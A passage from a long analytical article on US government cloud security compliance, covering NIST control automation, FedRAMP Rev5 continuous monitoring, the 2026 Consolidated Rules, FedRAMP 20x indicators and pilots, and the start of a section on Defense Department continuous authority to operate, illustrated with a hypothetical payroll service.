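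The tests and controls that NIST publishes this way are only samples, so counting them would not give the overall share. By February 2025 the series covered only three of its twelve planned areas (hardware, software and software vulnerabilities). NIST had not yet published the volumes on credentials and on accounts and privileges, which the payroll examples would need.

Any share of requirements that can be automated would also depend on the unit counted. NIST breaks controls down into assessment objectives, single statements that an assessor can mark as satisfied or not. heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework 800-53A Assessment Objectives* (2022), a post on a personal blog, counts 1,890 of them for moderate systems. The control on mobile devices has four. Three cover whether the organization has established requirements and guidance, and the fourth covers whether it authorizes the devices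 that connect. Software can compare the connected phones with an approved list, but it can't easily judge whether the guidance is any good. The control could therefore count as automatable, or as only a quarter automatable if each objective is counted separately.

Montesino and Fenz (2011), in *Information Security Automation*, counted how many controls could be automated in an older version of SP 800-53 and in the international standard ISO 27001. They considered implementing controls as well as monitoring them, whereas IR 8011 covers only testing, so their count measures something somewhat different.

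It is more useful to sort controls by the evidence that would settle whether they work.

Some controls, such as the login limit and encryption of the payroll database's disks, come down to configuration settings. Software checks them by reading a setting and comparing it with the required value, which SCAP scanners and InSpec do well.

Other controls need a live test. A backup program may be set to run every night and still produce files that nobody can restore, so the agency has to restore them to a spare machine and compare the records. Likewise, a firewall's settings may look right, but the convincing evidence is a failed connection attempt from outside. Software can run both tests on a schedule, though they need more equipment and carry more risk than reading a setting. They are also closer to NIST's definition of a test, which involves exercising something under specified conditions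 and comparing its actual and expected behavior.

The remaining controls depend on judgment. One requires the organization to consider the security effects of each proposed change before approving it, and another requires it to screen staff before giving them access. Software can confirm that every change has an approver's name and every employee has a screening date. NIST's plan for automating the second control is to track whether screening was completed. But an approver who clicks through fifty changes in a minute, without considering their security effects, still produces fifty records that look complete.

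For controls like these, assessors usually examine documents and interview people. NIST wrote in 2017 that both methods "require people". Takamura and Licata's draft drops that wording and attributes the difficulty of automating them to the need for more complex systems that can capture and interpret the material accurately. On that account, language models could do some of the reading, but someone would first have to measure their error rate.

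Many controls belong to more than one class. For multifactor authentication, software can read the setting and also try to log in with only a password. A person still has to decide which accounts count as privileged, and that decision determines N.

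## FedRAMP's monthly monitoring and its handling of change

An agency that runs its payroll on a company's cloud service can't scan the company's servers itself, so it depends on the company to run the checks and report the results. FedRAMP sets the schedule for both. Under Rev5, the older authorization route, providers have reported every month and asked permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026 replace both requirements. When the rules came out in June, most Rev5 providers were still on the old monthly cycle.

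### A year under Rev5

Each month the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases for known vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), which merges ten older guides, requires the scanner to log in to the machines wherever possible on moderate and high systems, because a scan from outside finds much less. The provider must also prove that nobody has altered the scanner's settings since an assessor validated them, and match every finding to an item in its inventory. A provider with 1,000 servers built from one standard image can scan a random sample, provided that an assessor vouches for the sample and the authorizing official approves the method.

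The provider then uploads an updated inventory and an updated plan of action and milestones for its agency customers, along with the raw scan files if an agency's agreement requires them.

The provider must fix critical and high risks within 30 days of discovery, moderate risks within 90 days and low risks within 180. These limits appear in FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, a page that FedRAMP now keeps for reference only. The limit for low risks is the newest, dating to January 2018 according to FedRAMP's *CSP Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide*. Providers changed their own processes to meet these limits. For example, *Update Vulnerability management process for FedRAMP SLAs* describes how GitLab, a software company seeking a moderate certification, plans to change its repair process to meet all three.

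Once a year an independent assessor tests a subset of the controls, including a core list from FedRAMP, any controls affected by changes to the system, and any not tested in the past three years. The assessor also checks that repairs the provider marked as closed are finished and that controls marked "not applicable" don't apply. The provider must also test its incident response and contingency plans every year.

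Each agency must review the monthly files itself and can't rely on the agency that first authorized the service to do it. FedRAMP acknowledged in the playbook that it lacked the capacity to monitor every Rev5 service. A provider with several agency customers has to coordinate their reviews, and FedRAMP recommends a one-hour meeting each month. Some groups let a few voting members decide. Others set a comment period, usually two weeks, after which silence counts as approval, so an agency can approve something it hasn't read.

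If a provider falls behind, the agency can ask for an explanation, demand a corrective action plan, or suspend or revoke the provider's authorization. The playbook suggests fairly lenient triggers. It has the agency ask for an explanation once five or more high-risk vulnerabilities are over 30 days old, and demand a corrective action plan once five are over 60 days old. A single high-risk vulnerability could stay open much longer without triggering either response, though agencies can choose stricter triggers.

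### One vulnerability under the old cycle

Suppose a provider sells payroll software with a moderate rating to three agencies and scans it on 3 March. On 5 March, someone publishes a serious flaw in the library the software uses to make PDF payslips. The provider finds the flaw at its next scan, on 2 April. The playbook bases severity on the flaw's public score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This flaw scores high, so the provider has until 2 May to fix it. If the provider fixes it that day, it will have met every deadline even though the flaw has been public for 58 days.

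If the provider installs a patch by 2 May, the agencies may never hear about the flaw. The playbook requires a separate entry in the plan of action for each vulnerability, but FedRAMP's guidance on the plan requires an entry for a scan finding during monitoring only when the finding is overdue. An agency that receives the raw scan files could find the flaw there if it checks them.

Now suppose the patch breaks the payslips. The provider can't report a false positive, because the flaw is real. It also can't claim an "operational requirement" (a flaw it can't remove, often because the system wouldn't work afterwards), because FedRAMP doesn't accept those for high risks. But it can block access to the payslip server from the internet and ask the agencies for a "risk adjustment" from high to moderate. If they agree, it has until 1 July, 90 days after discovery, to fix the flaw. It replaces the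 library in June and closes the item. An assessor confirms the repair at the next annual assessment, which might be months away.

If the library's maker hasn't released a patch, the flaw counts as a "vendor dependency". The provider must reduce the risk to moderate within 30 days and ask the maker for news every month.

The most useful step in this example was blocking access from the internet, which might take an afternoon. Under the old cycle, that step served mainly as grounds for an exception, because the public score describes the flaw in general and does not account for whether this server can be reached from the internet.

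### Repair times under the new rules

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) makes the server's location part of the calculation. The provider judges whether somebody is likely to be able to exploit the flaw, whether it is reachable from the internet, and how badly it could harm agencies. The harm ratings run from N1 (negligible) to N5 (catastrophic), as InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP's New Vulnerability Detection and Response Standard* explains. These are the time limits for Class C, the new name for moderate systems:

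| Potential harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The shortest time limit is 12 hours, for an N5 flaw in a Class D (high) system. Class B (low) systems have longer limits than Class C systems in most cases. The limits run from when the provider evaluates the flaw. *Knox's FedRAMP 20x Vulnerability Management Rubric*, from Knox Systems, gives Class C providers five days after detecting a flaw to evaluate it.

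If the payslip flaw rates N4 and is reachable and exploitable, a provider that checks every three days would have at most 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 days from publication, assuming its scanner can recognize the flaw immediately. The old cycle allowed about 60 days. By day 12, the provider only has to reduce the potential harm to a lower rating, after which a longer limit applies.

Providers now have more time to fix some flaws. Under the old cycle, they had 30 days to fix a flaw with a high CVSS score, even if nobody could realistically exploit it, whereas they now have 64 days for an N4 flaw of that kind. This seems a sensible use of limited staff time, but it depends on the provider's judgment. Anyone could look up a CVSS score and count 30 days, but an agency can't easily tell whether a provider was right to call a flaw unlikely to be exploited, and the provider has an obvious reason to be optimistic.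 As one safeguard, a companion rule described in a notice by FedRAMP (2026) requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

The limits are also recommendations that providers "should" meet, while "must" applies only to the general duties to detect, track and respond to vulnerabilities promptly.

FedRAMP has also widened its definition of "vulnerability" to include out-of-date statements about controls and failures in the detection process, such as a scanner losing access to some databases.

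### Why significant changes needed approval

NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. If a provider could move payroll data to another company's data center without asking, the authorizing official would be responsible for a risk they hadn't been told about.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* lists nine steps for the old request process. The provider first meets the official and presents an analysis of the likely security effects. If they agree that the change is routine, the provider goes ahead. Otherwise, the provider writes a formal request and brings in an assessor, who drafts a test plan. The official approves the request and the plan, the provider makes the change, and the assessor tests it. The official then decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must fix it or go back to the previous version.

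These steps applied to security improvements as well as to risky changes. In one of FedRAMP's examples, a provider replaces all its physical firewalls to remove a vulnerability. This change wasn't routine, so it needed approval. If the vulnerability was high-risk, the provider had 30 days to fix it, but giving less than 30 days' notice of a planned change was another of the playbook's suggested triggers. A provider that needed even a week to plan the replacement couldn't meet both limits. It could declare an emergency and notify the agency within five days afterwards, but that bypassed the approval process.

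Having several customers made it harder to get changes approved. The playbook warns providers not to assume that existing customers will approve new services or features. If none of them agrees to review a change, the provider has to find an agency that will. A new security feature, like a new payslip design, could be held up because nobody had time to read the request.

### Notice instead of permission

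In 2025 FedRAMP issued a standard that let providers make such changes without prior approval (Mondaq, *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*). MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP's board voted in early 2026 to support its wide adoption. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) described the aim as getting the latest capabilities to the government "without undue delay", but cautioned that providers would still need strict change management.

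The current categories and deadlines are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

| Type of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules, extra server capacity | No notice |
| Adaptive | An update with known breaking changes, a new scanning tool | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A different infrastructure supplier, a move from virtual machines to containers | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and again within 5 after verifying the result |
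| Class change | Moving the whole service from Class C to Class D | Get a new assessment |

The firewall replacement would probably be adaptive, so the provider could do it immediately and tell the agencies afterwards. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change before supplying the notices and the assessment.

Under these rules, a planned transformative change involves a wait of thirty business days, or six weeks, which is longer than the notice period in the old playbook. But the provider knows when the wait will end, whereas under the request process its length depended on how soon an official answered.

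The weak point is that the provider now chooses the category alone, whereas previously the official had to agree. The tests for each category are matters of degree. An adaptive change needs "some careful planning", while a transformative one needs significant new design, development and testing. FedRAMP's examples help with some cases. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive, but training on federal customer data is transformative. A provider that interprets the adaptive category too broadly avoids giving six weeks' notice. Providers have to keep records of how they classified each change, but only have to show them to FedRAMP on request.

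An official who objects to a planned change can still withdraw the agency's own authorization. But six weeks isn't enough time to move a payroll system to another service, so in practice the official has lost most of the power to refuse. As part of a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can again require an individual provider to get approval before making changes. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided FedRAMP finds out which providers need this requirement.

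### What the assessment covers

These rules apply only to the parts of a service that the assessment covers. Under Rev5, providers traditionally drew a boundary around the system and showed every service and data flow in one diagram. FedRAMP never finalized its draft guidance on where the boundary should go because, according to Schellman, the people involved couldn't agree on how much protection different types of data needed.

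FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* lets the provider set the scope and leave out components that don't affect the security of the service. The scope must still include the resources and connections that matter for confidentiality, integrity and availability. FedRAMP no longer requires the single diagram, which was probably out of date most of the time in a large cloud service. Rev5 providers could adopt the new scope from January 2026, but only through the significant change process.

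If the provider wrongly decides that an old payroll database is out of scope, no scan will cover it and the coverage figures will be too high, as in the earlier account example. An independent assessor can challenge the decision, but assessors must now examine every applicable FedRAMP rule as well as the controls. FedRAMP expects the hundreds of added rules to expand the assessment considerably, though it thinks most will be quick to check.

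### Fewer reports and more checks

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) replaces part of the monthly reporting with a shared report every three months. The report summarizes transformative changes, planned changes to the certification data, incidents and accepted vulnerabilities, among other things. FedRAMP defines an accepted vulnerability as one that the provider doesn't intend to fix fully or has left open beyond the maximum overdue period. Class C and D providers must also hold a meeting every three months, open to all their agency customers. FedRAMP recommends the meeting for Class B and makes it optional for Class A, the pilot level.

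Agencies can ask questions about each report, and the provider must share an anonymized summary of the answers with everyone. FedRAMP also asks providers not to publish at the beginning, middle or end of a quarter, so that agencies with many cloud services don't get all their reports at once.

FedRAMP's recommended checks became more frequent. For samples of similar machines, it recommends a check every seven days in Class B, every three days in Class C and every day in Class D. For anything likely to drift from its intended configuration, it recommends a check every month in Class B, every 14 days in Class C and every seven days in Class D.

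The provider needs frequent checks to find faults and start repairing them, while the agency needs reports to decide whether to keep accepting the risk. Frequent checks shorten the average delay in detection, as calculated earlier, but reporting every three months instead of every month raises the agency's average wait for a report from 15 days to about 45.

For the payslip flaw, the faster check matters far more, because the agencies couldn't have patched the library themselves. But for slower problems, such as repairs gradually taking longer or a growing list of accepted vulnerabilities, the agencies now have four scheduled chances a year to notice instead of twelve. Providers must report urgent matters outside this schedule. They must send separate notices of transformative changes, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires them to report the status of vulnerabilities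 likely to affect federal customers. The deadline for reporting some security incidents is as short as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

The more frequent checks aren't compulsory for Rev5, however. Class C and D providers on that route need to verify their machines only once a month, as before, while a Class C provider on 20x must do so every three days. A Rev5 provider could therefore report a third as often without checking any more often, and still meet every mandatory requirement.

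Fewer reports also help only if agencies read them. The rules require agencies to review each one, but FedRAMP notes that inspectors general and GAO commonly fault agencies for not monitoring their cloud services properly. Agencies that ignored twelve sets of files a year may or may not read four clearer summaries.

### When the rules take effect

The general deadline for the Consolidated Rules is 1 January 2027, but the individual rules for Rev5 have their own dates:

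| Rule | New Rev5 certifications | Existing Rev5 certifications | End of grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability Detection and Response | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Significant Change Notification | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Collaborative Continuous Monitoring | 1 January 2027 | 2 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

FedRAMP announced in March that existing providers would have to switch to Minimum Assessment Scope by their next annual assessment, and that the requirement would start on 1 January 2027.

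FedRAMP originally planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to start prioritizing repairs by public exposure, known exploitation, ease of automation and technical impact by 7 December 2026. Six days later FedRAMP called the monthly scanning that most Rev5 providers used "insufficient" and moved its own deadline to 7 December 2026. That gave providers less than six months to replace monthly scans with a 30-day repair limit, which had been the standard for years. During the new grace period, a provider that hasn't switched can keep its certification only under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After 7 March 2027 FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

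FedRAMP has made only small changes to these rules since the summer, and none to the deadlines. In September it clarified that some items in the three-month report don't apply to every provider, and in October it added references to SP 800-53 controls.

FedRAMP will accept the last new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. The end date usually given for Rev5 itself is 31 December 2028, though strictly that is when the Consolidated Rules expire. In *FedRAMP Rev5 Under CR26* (2026), InfusionPoints expects existing certifications to remain valid until "at least" then, while Elevate Consult expects FedRAMP to retire them no later than 2029.

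## FedRAMP 20x: measured outcomes and persistent validation

A Rev5 provider works through a list of SP 800-53 controls and explains how it implements each one. FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, starts from results instead, and the provider supplies measurements showing that it achieves them. FedRAMP scheduled 20x applications to open on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C, according to Trust Swiftly's *FedRAMP 20x Class D (High)* (2026).

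### From a control to an indicator

Suppose an administrator at the payroll provider logs in to a server and loosens a firewall rule to get a stuck payment file through, and everyone then forgets about the change. The provider's records still show the old rule, so the next engineer who consults them will be wrong about what the server accepts.

A Rev5 provider deals with this risk through several controls, including those on change control and on who may make changes, and describes its procedure for each. A 20x provider has to show how changes actually reach its machines. The outcomes a provider must show are called Key Security Indicators. The relevant one, KSI-CMT-RMV in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), requires providers to change machines through "the redeployment of version controlled resources rather than direct modification wherever reasonable". In practice, engineers keep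 the description of each server in files with a full history. To change a firewall rule, an engineer edits the file, a colleague reviews the edit, and software applies the new version without anyone logging in to the server. FedRAMP links this indicator to seven SP 800-53 controls.

FedRAMP doesn't tell providers how to measure this. Its guidance for providers, also titled *Key Security Indicators*, is "intentionally vague" about the activities FedRAMP expects, because they vary so much between services. It suggests that providers ask which activities produce the outcome, where they happen, and which measurements of them already exist.

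The payroll provider might compare the cloud platform's audit log, which records every change to a production machine, with the deployment tool's log, which records every change the tool made. Any change that appears only in the audit log was a direct modification. In a hypothetical month, the tool made 405 of 412 changes, or 98.3 percent. The other seven, including the Friday firewall rule, were direct modifications.

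The provider explains the measure in its Security Decision Record, which replaces the system security plan. FedRAMP requires five things for each indicator in Classes B, C and D:

| What the record must contain | The payroll provider's entry |
|---|---|
| The measure and its objective | Share of production changes made by the deployment tool, to keep servers identical to their files |
| The cycle on which it repeats | Daily |
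| Verification that the measure demonstrates the indicator | An engineer confirmed that direct changes lower the figure |
| Verification that the automation is accurate and sufficient | A second engineer reviewed the script and the list of logs it reads |
| Validation that the measure works as intended | Every month somebody makes a harmless direct change and confirms that the script finds it |

The record must also include past results. A Class B provider summarizes each metric over the last 30 days and, where it has the data, over the last year. A Class C provider adds every daily value for up to a year, so an agency could see the figure dip on the day of the firewall change.

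A provider may also have no measure for an indicator if it explains why and describes the resulting risk to customers. It must include similar explanations in the record for any FedRAMP rule it doesn't follow, and a senior official has to accept the reason.

### Who can see the evidence

The provider keeps the record in a trust center, a secure repository that FedRAMP treats as the complete and definitive source for a service's certification data. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires a compatible trust center. Wolfia's *FedRAMP certification data sharing rules for 2027* (2026), which covers the preview version of the rules, lists a trust center's duties, including on-demand access and programmatic access to all certification data. With programmatic access, an agency that uses 40 cloud services could have software collect their figures every morning instead of having an employee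 download 40 sets of files.

Providers must share this evidence with FedRAMP and with every agency that uses the service, but they don't have to make it public. FedRAMP says that in most cases they should also share it with potential customers, but doesn't require this because a company may choose whom it does business with.

### Persistent validation

FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard* defined persistent validation as systematically and repeatedly validating that a service's resources operate securely, as expected under the provider's goals for meeting the indicators. The 2026 rules no longer define the term separately but keep the practice as part of vulnerability detection.

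"Persistent" is a more accurate word than "continuous" because a persistent activity may be irregular or have gaps, provided that the gaps are intentional and documented and the provider always knows the activity's status. FedRAMP notes that this meaning matches the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal security policy.

The rules also separate verification from validation. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider verifies that its firewall rules are in place and then validates that the firewall blocks traffic.

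FedRAMP requires providers to verify and validate the status of their machines at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. It recommends a monthly check in Class A and has not yet set a 20x cycle for Class D. In Classes B to D, providers must also check everything that doesn't run on a computer, such as policies, procedures and employees, at least every three months. By the earlier calculation, the average delay in detection is 1.5 days for a Class C machine and about 45 days for a procedure. The longer delay seems tolerable for a training policy but is harder to defend for a procedure such as removing the access of people who have left, unless the provider also checks the accounts themselves.

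When a check fails, the provider must treat the failure as a vulnerability. The legal definition FedRAMP uses covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a system's controls, and FedRAMP includes gaps in the Key Security Indicators. The payroll provider must therefore evaluate, track, fix and report the open firewall rule, just as it would a published flaw in its software. If the rule exposes the server to a likely attack from the internet and the potential harm is N4, the recommended limit in Class C is four days.

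This is sensible because an attacker can get in through an open port as easily as through an unpatched library. It also keeps a failed compliance check from sitting in a spreadsheet until the next annual assessment. The rule covers the checking process too, so the provider has to repair the script if it stops receiving the audit log.

But the provider first has to decide what counts as a failure. The firewall change is clearly a failure, but 98.3 percent might be a pass or a fail. The draft standard required "clear pass/fail criteria" for each indicator. The final rule for the Security Decision Record requires objectives and measures but doesn't mention pass/fail criteria. This omission is strange because FedRAMP found in its second pilot that clearly defined failure criteria were among the practices that significantly sped up reviews.

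### What the assessor examines

A traditional assessor judges whether the provider meets each control, while an assessor under 20x spends more time examining the provider's own checks. The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* rules directed assessors to examine whether the automated and human validation processes were effective, complete and sound, and whether they covered every resource on the provider's list.

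To check the payroll provider's 98.3 percent, the assessor would want to know whether the audit log includes every production machine, whether an administrator can delete entries from it, and who follows up on the direct changes. If the log omits the database servers, the assessor should discover this by comparing it with another inventory.

The pilot rules prohibited assessors from relying on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. The final rules require assessors to verify that the provider's measures match their description and to validate that the measures have the intended effect. The warning about screenshots is now in a note, which says that this work requires a technical review, including of the code where appropriate. Providers must supply evidence for both steps, but technical explanations and demonstrations are only recommended. An earlier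 draft required providers to allow a complete assessment of the code and tools behind their checks, which would have given assessors firmer grounds to ask to see them.

An assessment in Classes B, C and D must cover all the indicators at least once a year. A Rev5 provider can still spread the assessment of many of its controls over three years, though FedRAMP recommends assessing all of them every time. The draft would have required a 20x assessment every nine months for moderate systems, but each follow-up would have covered only significant changes since the last one. A full annual review happens less often, but it can catch a check that has stopped working even though nobody reported a change.

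FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that assessors no longer recommend for or against certification under 20x. They also don't write a separate plan or report. They summarize their method and findings for each indicator, and the provider puts the summaries in its Security Decision Record. The provider may reformat the summaries but not change their meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning hasn't changed. According to FedRAMP's draft guidance, a summary should explain what the assessor examined, where the implementation failed or lacked support, and what remains in dispute. Assessors may also give advice, within limits meant to protect their independence.

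FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service. Each agency still makes its own risk decision about whether to grant an authorization to operate, as the assessment firm A-LIGN points out in *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*. An official who used to receive an assessor's overall verdict now receives a set of findings and has to judge what they mean for the agency.

FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* reported in May 2026 that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said many authorizing officials didn't know how to evaluate one. FedRAMP was holding support groups and visiting agencies to help.

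### The low-impact pilot of 2025

FedRAMP first tried the approach on low-impact services. The pilot ran from April to the end of September 2025, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A FedRAMP archive page, *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*, gives the end date as September 2026, but this is almost certainly a typo, since the next pilot began in November 2025.

Any provider of cloud-native software could join the pilot without an agency sponsor. Each provider submitted a status of true, false or partial for every indicator, with evidence and an assessor's verification. It also supplied a prototype for ongoing reporting on a significant share of the indicators. Providers designed their own data formats, and none of the formal participants chose OSCAL. A service could be authorized before it had achieved every outcome, but it had to correct any false or partial results during the 12-month authorization.

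FedRAMP received 26 complete packages between 30 May and 18 August. In July it authorized the first four services, from Flock Safety, InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta (FedRAMP, 2025). It had completed only 13 reviews by the end of September, and a government shutdown then stopped its meetings with providers until mid-November. Knox Systems counts 12 authorizations from the 26 packages. FedRAMP blamed the backlog on unexpected demand, but it was also short of staff. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that the program had 28 employees after losing about 50, and that its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million.

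FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could show a service's security in near real time while "improving confidence and overall security". The pilot supports the first part of that claim fairly well, but it is weak evidence for the second because the recap doesn't compare participants' security with other providers' or with their own before the pilot. The largest group of participants sold governance, risk and compliance tools, so many were already in the business of automating this kind of evidence. Even so, FedRAMP said the quality of submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing".

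### The moderate pilot of 2025–26

FedRAMP had planned to open the low-impact route to everyone before testing 20x on moderate systems. FedRAMP (2025) said in August that it changed the order because everyone was focused on when the second pilot would start.

The moderate pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and was much more selective. FedRAMP (2026) limited it to services that had passed the first pilot, AI services on its priority list, and tools it urgently needed, such as trust centers. Applicants had to present their approach in advance. The first group had only three providers, including the data-streaming company Confluent, whose proposal FedRAMP (2025) called "textbook quality". According to Thompson, each of the three got five or six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting a package. Twelve more providers joined in January.

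Fifteen providers took part and FedRAMP counted 14 qualifying submissions, so at least one provider presumably dropped out or failed to qualify. FedRAMP authorized the services in the first group on 6 March 2026 and had authorized six more providers by 27 April.

FedRAMP concluded that the indicators are "easily adapted to higher levels of security". The authorizations show that this can be done at the moderate level, but "easily" is doubtful because the first three participants were proven performers who received hours of coaching. An ordinary company applying through the open process will get much less help.

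According to the recap, assessors liked the collaboration but didn't know how deeply to test or how much to cover. This is a serious gap because the system depends on assessors to notice when a provider's measure is poor. One assessor could read the code of the payroll provider's script while another watched a demonstration of it, and both could believe they had done what FedRAMP wanted.

### Forty-six indicators and their rules

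After the pilots, FedRAMP cut its list of indicators from 60 to 46, according to its *Changelog* (2026), published with the preview of the new rules in May. Ten of the 14 removed indicators concerned FedRAMP's own procedures, such as change notices, and had confused pilot participants. FedRAMP turned these ten into ordinary rules. It also merged four indicators on training into one, and moved the indicator on phishing-resistant multifactor authentication into another on passwordless login. Most of the reduction was therefore reorganization, and FedRAMP warned that more than 150 rules apply to providers in addition to the indicators.

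The final list still has 46. Five appear in two versions, one marked optional, which probably means that these five are mandatory only for some classes.

FedRAMP rewrote most of the indicators to read as outcomes, but many still describe activities. Of the 46, 26 include the words "persistently reviewed". One requires persistent review of whether recovery plans match recovery objectives. A company could hold that review every month and still be unable to restore its payroll database. A separate indicator requires tests of the ability to recover, which is much closer to an outcome. Another requires a provider to review and demonstrate executive support for its security goals, but it is hard to think of a measure of executive support that would reassure a skeptical agency.

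### The unfinished Class D

Services in the highest class, D, can't yet get a 20x certification. FedRAMP's published schedule put the Class D pilot at the start of the 2027 fiscal year, in October 2026. On 16 November FedRAMP delayed the pilot to January 2027 and extended this phase of the program to at least June, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026). FedRAMP expected to announce new dates by mid-December.

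In its pilot proposal, FedRAMP wrote that it expects 20x Class D to give more assurance than the Rev5 version. It also expects that meeting needs unique to the government will add considerable costs, which few commercial services will be willing to pay in full. Thompson had sounded less sure in the spring, when she said that high-impact systems might have to stay on Rev5 for a significant time. FedRAMP designed 20x for cloud-native software that inherits much of its security from an infrastructure supplier, but a high-impact service may run its own data centers.

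The delay could leave companies seeking their first high-impact certification in summer 2027 with nowhere to apply. FedRAMP plans to stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and the Class D pilot may still be running then. FedRAMP could avoid this gap by moving one of those dates or opening 20x Class D early.

### Letting providers choose their own measures

The payroll provider reported that 98.3 percent of its changes went through the deployment tool. A competitor with the same 412 changes might classify the seven direct ones as emergencies, for which redeployment wasn't "reasonable", leave them out, and report 100 percent. An agency comparing the two figures would prefer the competitor, although the two providers differ only in which changes they counted.

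Critics of 20x can fairly object that a provider has a strong incentive to choose measures that make it look good and thresholds it already meets. FedRAMP answers that it mostly doesn't mandate numbers because services differ, and that providers compete to show agencies better measurements.

The argument that services differ too much for a universal target is good. A service that replaces all its servers every night can reasonably aim for no direct changes, but one that maintains large databases may have to alter them in place. A universal target of 99 percent would be too easy for the first and perhaps harmful for the second. A fixed target would also encourage providers to do only enough to meet it, which is how many of them treated the old controls.

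The argument about competition is weaker, because it assumes that agencies can see the evidence, understand it and act on it. A provider doesn't have to show its record to an agency that isn't yet a customer. Companies' percentages can't be compared without common definitions, which don't exist, and in May most agencies hadn't read any packages. Some agencies have no alternative supplier. Three AI services were available only through 20x, according to FedTech, and an agency that already runs its payroll on a service won't leave over one poor metric. An agency may not be able to demand a stricter threshold either. The preview version of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) prohibited agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need, although agencies could still ask questions.

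FedRAMP also tells providers that every indicator should measure something their business cares about. That gives engineers a reason to keep the measurements accurate, but a company's interests and an agency's can differ. For example, a payroll company notices an outage within minutes because customers complain, but it may care less about a slow, undiscovered leak of federal employees' data.

The assessor is the better safeguard. A competent one would ask what the competitor had excluded from its 100 percent and put the answer in the record, where every agency customer could read it. The daily history also helps, because an agency can compare a Class C provider's current and past performance even if it can't compare two providers. If the share of direct changes doubles over six months, the agency can ask why. But the comparison works only while the provider counts in the same way, and the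 rules for the record don't expressly require a provider to mark the date when it changes a metric's definition.

FedRAMP could fix much of this without setting universal targets by restoring the requirement for pass/fail criteria and making each provider publish what its measure excludes and when the definition last changed. The competitor could still choose its own threshold, but it would have to list the seven emergency changes next to its 100 percent figure.

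## Continuous authority to operate in US defense

Under 20x, officials still judge one cloud service at a time. With a continuous authority to operate (cATO), the Defense Department instead approves an organization's process for producing software. The organization can then deploy each new release without seeking approval again, as long as the release stays within agreed limits.

Most of these organizations are software factories, the department's term for the people, tools and processes that produce software for a group of users. They practice DevSecOps, in which development, security and operations staff share one largely automated process instead of passing work between offices.

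### One code change from commit to production

In this invented example, an Air Force software factory maintains a payroll application. A developer corrects its flight pay calculation and adds an open-source library for handling dates. She commits the change, which means saving it to the team's version-controlled code repository, and a colleague reviews it.

The commit starts the pipeline, a series of automated steps with control gates between them. Each gate is a rule engine that stops the change if a test result falls outside a set threshold. The first tool reads the source code for common mistakes. The second lists every library in the application and looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities. The date library has a serious vulnerability and the threshold is zero, so the gate stops the change. The developer switches to a repaired version and commits again. This time the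 change passes, and a third tool runs the application in a test environment and sends it malformed input. The application handles the input properly, so the pipeline installs the new version in production that afternoon.

The authorizing official approved the thresholds in advance and can see the results on a dashboard, but did not approve this release. Under a traditional authorization, someone would first have had to decide whether the new library was a significant change.

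Monitoring continues after the release. If the application starts contacting an unfamiliar server, software can shut it down and alert the cybersecurity service provider, a certified unit that watches defense systems for attacks and helps respond to them. At least five parties can therefore stop something:

| Who or what | What they can stop |
|---|---|
| The colleague who reviews the code | This change |
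| A control gate | Any change outside its threshold |
| Automated defenses in production | A running copy that misbehaves |
| The official responsible for another system, such as a ship's | Installation on that system |
| The chief information security officer | All releases under the cATO, by revoking it |

Some checks report a software package's risks without blocking it. Platform One, an Air Force development platform, keeps Iron Bank, a store of more than 1,500 mostly commercial software packages. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment* (2025), George Lamb, an official in the department's chief information office, described how Iron Bank scans each package and supplies a risk assessment instead of a pass or fail. "We put insecure software in production all the time," Lamb said, adding that his colleagues attach caveats and are careful about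 where it runs. This is a legitimate way to accept a known risk, but it works only if the people who install the software read the caveats.

### Kessel Run and the first cATO

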